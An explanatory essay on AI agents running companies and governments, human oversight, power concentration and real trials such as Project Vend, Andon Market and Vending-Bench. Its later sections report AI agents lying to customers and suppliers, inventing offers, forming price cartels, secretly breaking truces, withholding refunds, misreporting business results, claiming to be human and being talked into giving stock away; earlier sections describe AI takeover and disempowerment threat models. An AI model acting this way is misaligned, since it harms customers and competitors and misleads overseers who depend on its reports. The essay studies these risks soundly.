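# AI-run companies and rulers without human oversight, and economies run for a single measure

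## What does it mean for an AI to run a company or a state with no one checking it?

An AI-run company is one in which AI agents make the management decisions, whoever owns it. An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as sending orders or moving money. Governments can also hand decisions to such agents. People who study the risks of AI have two worries about this. One is that a company or a ruler relying on AI could become very powerful while needing so few people that nobody remains in a position to object. The other is that an economy of such companies could keep raising its profits and growth after those figures no longer reflected anything people want.

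Suppose AI agents run a firm that sells bicycles online. One agent watches the stock and orders frames from suppliers. Another reads job applications, interviews candidates and makes offers, and a third changes the prices every hour. A managing agent divides the budget among them and is considering a ten-year lease on a warehouse. On the first of each month, the owner gets a report written by the managing agent.

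At least one startup wants to build something close to a company run by an unchecked AI. Skyfall AI announced in July 2026 that it hoped to buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and let its AI run much of it. According to *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026), which cites Forbes, the AI would oversee pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, with human involvement shrinking over time.

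A government tax office could run the same way as the bicycle shop. One agent picks the returns to audit, another sets the penalties, another awards the contract for the office's computers, and the minister signs whatever they send up. The United Arab Emirates has announced plans in this direction. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, said that half of government sectors and services would move within two years to AI agents for "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. He said in The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026) that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time". The first agents are more limited. They cover procurement, tax audit, customer service and technical support, and Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid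 Al Maktoum attends national retreat* presents them largely as help for human teams. In November 2026 the cabinet approved a full strategy and the government named 17 partners to supply the technology, according to Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap*.

### Four abilities

The bicycle firm or the tax office can let software make decisions and still be under human control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not disempower people, who may still have effective decision rights, options for replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. To make this a usable test, we define human oversight here as four things people must be able to do.

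- *See*: find out what the system did, and why, from some source other than the system. The bicycle owner who reads only the managing agent's report is already weak on this one.
- *Refuse*: stop a decision before it takes effect. An approval button counts only if the person pressing it has the time and the knowledge to say no.
- *Reverse*: undo a decision afterwards. A price change takes a minute to undo. A ten-year lease or a mass dismissal does not.
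- *Replace*: remove the system, or the people directing it, and have the work carry on. If only the managing agent can make sense of the supplier contracts and the pricing history, the owner can get rid of it only by closing the shop.

All four abilities can remain in law but stop working in practice. Qureshi, introducing an interview with Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, describes a future in which law, elections, public pressure and the threat of strikes still exist on paper but have almost no effect. So we should ask of any arrangement who could actually use each ability next week, and what they would lose by using it.

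Nor does anyone have to take the abilities away. Sienicki and Sienicki express the relation between AI systems and the people governing them as a gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI(t) stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t, and C_control(t) for the combined capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt them. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the formula is shorthand, and a widening gap need not mean danger if the margin was ample at the start. Still, the formula describes the most ordinary way of losing oversight. If the pricing agent goes from a hundred changes a day to a million and the owner hires only one more reviewer, she keeps every right she had before, but almost all the changes go unreviewed.

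### Three cases that look alike from outside

"No one is checking the AI" can describe three different situations, and in each it helps to ask who has lost the four abilities.

In one case, a person rules through obedient AI. The ruler or chief executive can still see what the AI does, refuse or reverse its decisions, and replace it. Everyone else has lost those abilities, because AI now carries out the orders that officers, officials, managers and workers might have refused. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that strikes and uprisings lose their power once AI does the economic and military work, since people then have no valuable labour to withhold and no force to exert. Democracy might not visibly end. In a scenario from the 80,000 Hours interview with Hadshar, elections continue and the candidate who offers the nicest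 material benefits wins, while a small group of oligarchs settles foreign policy and investment behind the scenes.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's aims match those its developers or users intend. It doesn't protect the public from such a ruler, because the system is doing what its user intends. An AI that sometimes refuses might protect them. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by sending 24 language models requests for help with shifting power. The models refused 3.1% of requests in which the user would gain power without taking it from anyone, and 23.6% of those in which the user would take it from somebody else. Within that second group, they refused 41.3% of requests when the loser was a whole society and 13.8% when it was one individual. Each request was a single message that named no method, and the models' reasoning was switched off,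 so the results are weak evidence of how an agent would behave halfway through a long job. Still, current models plainly don't always obey, and they don't reliably refuse either. A ruler who controls how a model is trained could also try to train the refusals out.

In another case the AI pursues its own aim, or a mistaken version of the aim it was given, and the owner has lost oversight along with everyone else. For example, she might tell the managing agent to raise quarterly profit, and it might quietly drop the brake inspections. Sienicki and Sienicki list poorly specified objectives and unexpected generalisation (a system applying what it learned to new situations in ways nobody foresaw) among the sources of dangerous behaviour in systems without malice. Such a system might also find more money or continued operation useful for its aim, which would give it a reason to get round the owner's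 controls. Whether it does so depends on the system and its constraints. The internal checks (instructions, monitoring and the off switch) fail, but courts, customers, competitors and the police may all still act as checks, and for a bicycle shop they would probably be enough.

In the remaining case, nobody is in charge. Many AI-run firms compete, and each does what its owner asked. Every owner can inspect her own system and switch it off, but she doesn't, because she would quickly lose her customers to a rival. Oversight works for each firm but fails for the economy as a whole, because no one can see, refuse or reverse what all the firms are doing together. Collective checks such as regulation and consumer demand fail, and removing any one company or executive changes very little.

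Hadshar's *New 80k problem profile* reports two objections to separating human takeovers from AI takeovers. The first is that most scenarios would involve both and be hard to classify at the time. The second is that it may hardly matter who ends up in charge if most of the value of the future is lost either way. An invented scenario in her profile for 80,000 Hours illustrates the first objection. A company called Apex AI supplies the advisory systems for a powerful government council, and those systems subtly favour Apex. An outsider who noticed the bias would struggle to tell whether Apex's executives had ordered it or the systems had developed it on their own.

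The distinction is still useful because a remedy for one problem can make another worse. Better alignment helps an owner whose agent has a mistaken aim, but it also gives a would-be ruler a more reliable tool. Spreading powerful AI across many companies makes it harder for one person to rule through it, but it also adds competitors to the race that nobody controls. A policy that sounds like "more oversight" may strengthen one person's oversight at the expense of everyone else's.

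### Measures and maximisers

A measure, or proxy, is a number that stands in for something people care about but cannot count directly. Profit, for example, is a rough proxy for usefulness to customers. Under the UAE plan, the government will assess ministers during the two-year changeover partly on how quickly they implement the new standards. Speed of adoption is a proxy for better government here, and a minister could score well on it while serving the public badly. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking the thing it stands for once it becomes a target.

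A maximiser is a system that always picks the action with the highest expected value of one measure. In symbols, it picks the action *a* that maximises E[M | *a*], where M is the measure. Suppose the bicycle firm can buy brake pads from two suppliers. It expects a profit of $2.00 million with the safer pads and $2.01 million with the worse ones, after allowing for the likely lawsuits. A profit maximiser buys the worse pads, because injuries affect its choice only through their effect on expected profit.

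Hardly any company single-mindedly maximises one measure, because the people in it want other things too and act on them. An AI agent need not be a maximiser either. A model that declines to help with a power grab when assigned that task is not maximising its success at the task. Whether AI-run companies would come closer to being maximisers than human-run ones is an important open question.

"Scoreboard economy" is a working label for an economy whose profits and growth figures rise without serving anyone's wants. The nearest established term is "ascended economy", from the 2016 Slate Star Codex essay *Ascended Economy?*, which describes AI-run firms trading with one another until their business has nothing to do with people. The definition is deliberately strict. An economy that makes ten people extremely rich and leaves everyone else with nothing would be horrific, but it is not a scoreboard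 economy, because it serves the wants of those ten people.

### How concentrated power is now

Power in that economy of ten would be concentrated, meaning that very few actors could impose their decisions on everyone else and nobody could remove them. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, a paper by Stead and Hobbs published in June 2026 by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, defines the extreme form. Adapting the sociologist Max Weber, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They call a concentration of power extreme only if it meets three conditions: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, that actor or group uses the power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

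A company with sole access to the best AI model would meet only the condition about acquiring power. The entrenchment condition is harder to meet, and the four abilities, especially *replace*, help meet it. Stead and Hobbs describe several routes to entrenchment. A leader may stop needing the generals or board members who could have removed him. Rival countries may fall too far behind to challenge him, values built into AI systems may outlive the person who chose them, and a society may come to depend on systems that no longer have an alternative.

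Others use the phrase far more loosely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, covers any AI-driven concentration of power and resources that leads to an unequal sharing of the benefits. It includes a comment that centralisation has already arrived, citing how much of the S&P 500 share index its ten largest companies make up. That comment is fair under the broad definition, but a huge market value doesn't meet the strict one as long as courts, tax authorities and shareholders can still overrule the firm.

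Economic output is fairly spread out. According to the 80,000 Hours profile, no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP, and no company earns as much as 1%. The company figure is based on Walmart, whose revenue of $680 billion is the largest of any company and equals about 0.6% of the $110 trillion world GDP. Walmart's true share is smaller, because GDP counts only the value each business adds, while revenue includes what Walmart paid its suppliers. Political power is less evenly spread, with almost six billion people living in countries without free and fair elections.

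AI-run companies would depend on equipment that already comes from very few companies, even though the world's output is widely spread. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of global AI computing capacity. These shares do not amount to power over everyone else.

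There are two claims to test. The first is that AI could remove the human checks on a company or a ruler. For this to be true, the people who can now see what the company or ruler is doing, refuse to carry out orders, reverse decisions and replace leaders would have to lose those abilities in practice. How much this mattered would depend on size. A bicycle shop without oversight is mainly a problem for its owner and customers. The second claim is that social and political life could come to be run for a single measure. This would take much more than companies pursuing profit, which they already do. Courts, schools and parliaments would also have to put the measure first whenever it conflicted with what people wanted. Either claim could be true without the other. A ruler with obedient AI might care about glory or religion and be indifferent to growth, and an economy run for a single measure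 might have no ruler.

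## Why have owners and rulers needed other people until now?

A company owner who wants to skip brake inspections needs mechanics who will go along with it, and they may refuse, resign or warn the customers. Rulers have the same problem on a larger scale because they need soldiers to fight, officials to govern and taxpayers to fund both. The argument that AI could free owners and rulers from human checks starts from this dependence on other people and has five steps.

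1. Owners need workers and customers. Rulers need soldiers, officials and taxpayers.
2. These people can refuse. They can strike, desert, stop buying, or carry out an order so slowly that it fails.
3. Refusal is expensive for whoever depends on them, so owners and rulers make concessions to prevent it, such as wages, schools, legal rights and votes.
4. If AI does the work, refusal costs the owner or ruler very little.
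5. The reason for the concessions then weakens, and owners and rulers may withdraw them.

There is some historical evidence for the third step. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) cites research by the economists Acemoglu and Robinson, which concluded that European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to prevent riots and strikes, which endangered them personally and stopped the factories. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that states had a reason to educate people and give them political rights when they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers.

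Being needed doesn't by itself protect people, though. King Leopold needed Congolese labour to extract the Congo's wealth, but his armed force could compel people to work. People gain influence when they can refuse without being punished or forced to comply, so anyone making this argument has to specify who can do that.

### The price of loyalty

Selectorate theory is an attempt to state this precisely. In *Political Competition and Economic Growth*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001) define two groups. The selectorate is everyone with some chance of becoming one of the leader's key backers. The winning coalition is the smaller group whose support the leader needs. Every adult in Saddam Hussein's Iraq could vote, but his winning coalition was only the Republican Guard and his own clan. Bill Clinton's in 1992 was roughly the 43% of voters who chose him. Leopold's coalition was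 his armed force and did not include the labourers.

Suppose a ruler has a budget of 100 and W essential supporters. He can divide the money among them, giving each 100/W, or spend it all on a public good, such as clean water, that is worth 0.2 to each supporter and also benefits everyone else. The supporters prefer the water if 0.2 is more than 100/W, so W must exceed 500. With 5,000 supporters, each would get only 0.02 in cash, so a ruler who wants to stay in power provides the water. With 50 supporters, each would get 2 in cash, ten times what the water is worth.

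If drones and software replace most of the officers and officials this ruler relied on, and his essential supporters fall from 5,000 to 50, the waterworks becomes a bad way to stay in office, even though his character hasn't changed. He may not have to hand over the full 100 either, because a supporter who defects to a rival has no guarantee of a place in the rival's coalition. In a later version of the theory, the long-run chance of getting one is W/S, the number of essential supporters divided by the size of the selectorate. With 50 places and 10,000 eligible people, that is one in 200. The supporters will therefore accept less, and the ruler can keep the difference.

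The numbers are invented, and a real ruler would mix the two kinds of spending. Machines also make new people essential, such as the engineers who maintain the drones and anyone who can switch them off. W would fall a long way but not to zero, so an AI-assisted coup would still need some accomplices.

Some evidence for the basic pattern comes from within Tanzania. In *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compared districts by the size of their winning coalitions, meaning the number of supporters the president needed in each. Districts with small coalitions got more maize vouchers and road building, while those with large ones got better access to health care and more household electricity. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith helped create the theory, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

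### When revenue does not depend on citizens

A ruler also has to pay for all this, and it matters where the money comes from. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, write the ruler's budget as

R + N·r·f(g) ≥ p·g + W·z

The right-hand side is spending on an amount g of public goods at price p, plus a private reward z for each of the W supporters. The left-hand side is income. N residents pay tax at rate r on what they produce, f(g), which rises with public goods because healthy and informed people produce more. R is income that does not depend on how productive the residents are, such as oil income or foreign aid.

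When R is zero, a ruler who neglects schools and censors the news cuts his own tax revenue. If R is large, he can do both and stay rich. He also has a reason to restrict the press and freedom of assembly, because they help people organise against him. AI would enter the formula through R if taxes on AI companies came to replace taxes on people's work.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested the idea on 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. In states with the smallest coalitions and growing unrest, extra oil or aid income worth 10% of GDP reduced the public goods that help people organise by about a fifth of a standard deviation five years later. In states with large coalitions, it had no significant effect. The measures are crude (the index of public goods counts radios and general strikes), but the difference suggests that oil and aid income does most harm where few people could remove the ruler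 anyway.

Researchers disagree about the wider claim that resource wealth helps keep authoritarian governments in power, which is one form of the "resource curse". Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, found no such curse using data going back to 1800 and statistical models that allow for lasting differences between countries. They judged that 45 of 53 countries that relied on resources had either benefited or been unaffected.

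Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. Before 1918, no country produced even $100 of oil per person in a year, and until the late 1960s a handful of international companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments took control of that money in the 1970s. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers, or five times the rate if only countries producing at least $500 of oil per person count as producers. Andersen and Ross also point out that the tally of 53 countries had no comparison group. Those countries became slightly more democratic, but countries without oil moved much further toward democracy.

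Andersen and Ross have the stronger argument, because the theory is about rulers who receive the oil money, and for most of the period since 1800 they didn't. But their result shows only that autocracies with oil stay autocratic, and the argument about AI also needs evidence that democracies with oil stop being democratic. The result also suggests that the effect of AI would depend on who collects the profits. A country whose citizens lose their jobs to a foreign company's AI might get none of the revenue, and its government would then be poorer but no less dependent on its people.

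### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) extend the resource curse to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most or all human work. They argue that once such AI exists, companies will have no reason to hire people, and states will have no economic reason to educate them or keep them healthy. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. An oil state still needs people to staff its ministries and army, but AI and robots could replace them too. An oil state also has a long-term reason to build up other industries because oil runs out, while a state that depends on AI for income would not.

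Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse was under way if rich countries came to depend on AI companies for government revenue to anything like the extent that Saudi Arabia depends on oil. Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the revenue of the average state in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

A common reply is that people will always want humans in jobs such as teaching and nursing. Drago and Laine accept that parents may want a human teacher, but they worry about who would pay for the school once neither the state nor the parents earn anything from people's work.

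Resource income alone doesn't determine how well a country's people live, however. Drago and Laine cite a comparison by the political scientists Eibl and Hertog of two autocracies with similar resource income, a little over $8,000 per person a year. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. This fits the dependence argument, but Drago and Laine respond that a ruler can take back such concessions later, and that AI surveillance and cheap drones could make revolt hopeless.

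Norway is harder for Drago and Laine to explain because it gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, yet has saved over $300,000 per citizen in a public fund and remains a healthy democracy. They reply that Norway had strong institutions before it found oil and that few countries can copy it. That is true of poor autocracies that strike oil, but several of the countries best placed to profit from AI already have elections and working courts. Drago and Laine don't think the bad outcome is certain either. Drago told the Limitless Podcast that the curse is a set of incentives, and that powerful people might still care about everyone else despite them.

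### Losses that feed one another

The intelligence curse mostly concerns the incentives of powerful people. Kulveit and colleagues describe a decline that could happen without malicious people or a sudden jump in what AI can do. They argue that the economy, the state and culture serve people reasonably well partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. All three also depend, they say, on human work and thought, which keeps them tied to human needs even when nobody is steering. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than deliberate steering and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

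In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Most of the economy, in other words, consists of people making things for other people, who can buy them because they also have jobs. If AI takes the jobs, people lose influence as workers and then, unless someone gives them money, as customers. (Whether firms could then prosper by selling mainly to each other is a separate question.)

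The state similarly stops being tied to people's interests when it no longer needs their taxes, or officials who can use their own judgement. Culture has also depended on people, though less obviously. Beliefs that ruin the people who hold them have tended to die out along with their communities. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on ideas could keep such beliefs going without those communities.

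Kulveit and colleagues argue that business, the state and public opinion can spread harmful influence to one another as easily as they can correct one another. The state can regulate business, and public opinion can restrain the state, but the tobacco industry used its money to influence both politicians and public attitudes. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying for looser rules, then replace more workers and lobby harder.

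Remedies can also move the problem somewhere else. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This keeps people fed and gives them money to spend. But citizens now depend on the government for their living, which gives it power over them, and it no longer needs them for revenue. The arrangement works only if the state stays responsive to people after losing one of its main reasons to do so.

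*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. Data centres and chip factories need political stability and paying customers, and mass unemployment could threaten both. The process might therefore stall partway, but if economic collapse caused the stall, people would still be harmed.

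Carvalho presents his scenario as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome, in which GDP could shrink. In the part about concentrated wealth, governments give AI companies lighter rules to keep up with foreign rivals. Other firms dismiss their staff and reorganise around AI, and the AI companies can then raise prices and take much of the profit. Income tax revenue falls just as more people need welfare, so governments have to bargain with the AI companies for money, and the companies gain a say in public spending. They could also cut off a country or firm that displeased them, which Carvalho compares to a national strike. The power to withhold labour would pass from workers to the companies that supply the AI.

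Carvalho acknowledges that cheap AI that anyone could run would weaken this mechanism, but he thinks another would remain. A feudal lord treated his peasants harshly but needed them, along with a steward, a blacksmith and a butcher, and he had obligations to them. Someone whose machines supplied everything would need none of these people and might rarely meet them, so both sympathy for them and the self-interested reason to look after them could fade. Carvalho concludes that elites would have no material reason to support a universal basic income and might dismantle public schooling, health care and pensions.

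### Influence that does not come from work

Pensions are hard to reconcile with the argument that rulers treat people well because they depend on their work. Retired people mostly do no paid work and cost the state a great deal, yet governments treat them with care. Even when no employer needs them, they vote, own property, hold shares and can go to court, and their families and neighbours would be outraged if the state abandoned them.

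Votes are a particular problem for predictions of democratic decline based on selectorate theory, because replacing a worker with a machine doesn't take away the worker's vote. As long as elections decide who governs, the winning coalition still numbers in the millions, and in the example above a leader with millions of essential supporters builds the waterworks. If ordinary people owned much of the AI industry through pension funds or a public fund like Norway's, they would also have an income and some say over the companies without working. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could stay well off this way, but expect people's share of economic decisions to shrink.

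Proponents of the dependence argument answer each of these points. Pensioners have always lived in societies that ran on other people's work, and the officials and police who uphold their rights have parents of their own. A share's value depends on a court's willingness to enforce it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues regard independent courts and a free press largely as results of a large winning coalition, so these might not outlast it. Kulveit and colleagues think elections could decide less and less as politicians turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Votes can also count for less than they seem to. In many Indian constituencies, according to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a local patron could deliver a whole block of votes, so national leaders had to please the patrons more than the voters.

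These answers show that each protection could fail, but not that all of them would. Someone would have to dismantle them while voters, judges and shareholders could still fight back. The oil-rich democracies are the best evidence that established institutions can survive when a state gets much of its money from something other than its citizens' work. But Norway still relies on Norwegian soldiers, judges and tax inspectors, who could refuse an order to cancel an election. No country has ever run without such people, so there is no direct historical evidence of what would happen if one did.

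## Can an AI run a company today?

Since 2025 Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems for safety, has had AI agents run vending machines, a shop and a café. The agents can do most of a shopkeeper's individual tasks: they find suppliers, set prices, answer customers and interview staff. But neither the shop nor the café had made a profit by autumn 2026, and people still supply the money and correct the agents' mistakes.

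### An office shop

In spring 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and Andon Labs put a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payments in Anthropic's San Francisco office and let an agent run them as a shop. They called the trial Project Vend and the agent Claudius. Willison quotes Claudius's instructions in *Project Vend*, including the sentence "Your task is to generate profits" and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs staff filled the fridge and, without telling Claudius, acted as the wholesaler.

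The shop lost money. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. When employees started asking for cubes of tungsten, a very dense metal, it quoted prices without looking up the cost and sold cubes for less than it had paid. An employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when they were 99% of the customers. Claudius announced that it would end discount codes but was offering them again within days. At one point it claimed to be human and promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

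Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that a second phase went much better. Claudius now ran on newer models and could see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers with a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Weeks with a loss became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most effective changes was a rule that Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

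Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI boss, Seymour Cash, to make it stricter. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Cash and Claudius used the same underlying model, which Anthropic thinks is why they shared many blind spots. This suggests that one agent may be a poor overseer of another, at least when both use the same model.

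People had to step in when the agents got into trouble. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius offered a staff member $10 an hour to guard the fridge, well below California's minimum wage. After a muddled vote on what to name the CEO, Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected CEO, and the project's overseers had to take back control. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal reporters testing the agent in their newsroom talked it into giving away its entire stock.

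Anthropic still kept all four abilities of oversight. Its staff could *see* what the agents were doing by reading the agents' messages to each other. They could *refuse* a purchase because Claudius had no means of paying and had to ask a person. Most mistakes were small enough to *reverse* or absorb. Anthropic could also *replace* the system, and it changed the underlying model twice within the year while the shop stayed open. Oversight was easy because the business was tiny. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists total sales of a little over $14,000 across the company's seven vending machines.

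### A shop with human staff

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop on Union Street in San Francisco. Its founders signed a three-year lease at about $7,500 a month, then gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and an instruction to make a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, which is based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It runs the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. The rent comes to about $270,000 over three years, so people made the biggest financial decision in the business before Luna started.

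By late April the shop had lost $13,000, according to The New York Times' *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). SFGate, as quoted by Slashdot, reported that by September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 and sales were far below the cost of running the AI. SFGate's reporter had to order a can of soda from Luna by phone, even though a human clerk who could have sold it in seconds was standing by, and Luna misheard the brand.

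Luna's own statements would be a poor basis for judging the business. *On Running a Real Business*, an account in Luna's voice from 13 days after the opening, mentions growing revenue, deals with local artists and a book club, but the shop was losing thousands of dollars. According to Moneywise, Luna also told an NBC interviewer why it had picked a particular brand of tea, then emailed minutes later to admit that the shop sells no tea. Andon Labs can tell how the business is doing because it also has the sales records and the bank balance.

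Luna recommended the shop's first dismissal only after Andon Labs staff asked it to look up its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. The worker had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and had responded to the lateness with warnings and extra training. People at the company reviewed the recommendation before carrying it out. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, suspects that the humans led Luna to the decision, and reports that Luna quickly recommended a replacement who had missed the scheduled interview.

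Luna decides the pay. The New York Times found that one employee got $24 an hour and the other two got $22, a difference Luna attributed to experience, and that none got benefits. But Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees the wages. The company wrote that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," and added "For now," according to Fortune (2026).

The staff can also refuse some orders. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum that he sometimes ignores an order to check the back room because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna has also mistaken a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and repeatedly asked him to remove it. He called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility over time off, but said he almost felt as if he were running the store himself. The shop still depends on staff disobeying orders like these, which robot clerks would not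 do.

Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, started in mid-April 2026 with $21,000. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that within about a month Mona had spent more than $16,000 and sold $5,700 of food and drink. Mona arranged the electricity, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bakeries. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu uses. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. When old orders drop out of it, Mona no longer has a record of them.

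A Stockholm café run by an AI called Mona was still losing money seven months after opening. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café makes fewer than 10 sales on most days, and that on many days the AI costs at least as much as the café takes in.

It is hard to tell how much of this is the agents' fault. A person would probably have remembered the gloves, but might also have failed to sell candles and board games in a neighbourhood that already had plenty of shops. New shops often lose money, and Andon Labs didn't test a human manager with the same budget on the same street.

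### What agents do when told to maximise money

Andon Labs can compare agents more fairly in a simulation called Vending-Bench. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a virtual vending machine for a simulated year, and its score is the average of five runs. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and some deliveries arrive late. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and sends or receives 3,000 to 6,000 messages in a run, with no user to consult. Each run is scored only on the final bank balance.

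The prompt is much more aggressive than the one Claudius had. Manthorpe (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that it tells the agent to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance. The experiment can therefore show how far the model goes along with an instruction to act as a maximiser.

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 set a record with an average of $8,017.59, against $5,478.16 for the previous leader, Gemini 3 Pro. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that it did so partly by telling a customer it had processed a refund when it hadn't. According to the website Claude World, the model also told a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone, though it was buying from others too, and got a 40% price cut as a result. In the Arena, a version of the test in which several agents run machines at the same location, it persuaded all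 three competitors to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. These are single episodes, so they don't show how often the model behaved this way.

Andon Labs found similar deception in two later Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, but found none in the next model, Opus 4.8. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still joined price cartels, though less often, and earned less than its predecessors. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, also from Andon Labs, describes Claude Fable 5 returning to the old tactics. It invented a cheaper offer from another distributor to push a supplier's price down, and it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena, it was the only model to propose fixing prices. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed price-fixing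 cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

In July 2026 Andon Labs published an Arena contest between Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese model. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes.

Suppose customers buy 300 bottles a day and always choose the cheapest. If all three sellers keep to the agreed price of $2.15, each sells 100 bottles at a profit of 65 cents and makes $65. A seller who drops to $2.14 sells all 300 at a profit of 64 cents and makes $192, at least until the others respond. An agent that cares only about its balance therefore has a reason to agree on a price and then undercut it, unless it expects the others' reaction to cost it more than it gains.

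Across all the runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 dropped one agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week, while both rivals undercut it. Opus 5 also went into wholesaling without being instructed to, and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. At one point it recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but it later moved toward similar deals.

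Over six Arena runs, Opus 5 paid its customers $8.54 in refunds and Sol paid $655, a difference of about $108 a run. In one run Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and had no clear penalty. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) puts Opus 5's average final balance at $11,182, the highest of the three. If the figures come from the same runs, Opus 5 saved about 1% of its balance by withholding refunds. Like the bicycle firm that chose worse brake pads for an extra $10,000, it gave up something customers cared about for a very small gain.

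It is less clear whether dishonesty increased earnings overall. Opus 4.8 was more honest and earned less, but the two models may have differed in other ways. TechRepublic describes Sol as the winner of the July contest despite its refunds, which conflicts with the Vending Times figure, but in both accounts paying the refunds hardly hurt Sol.

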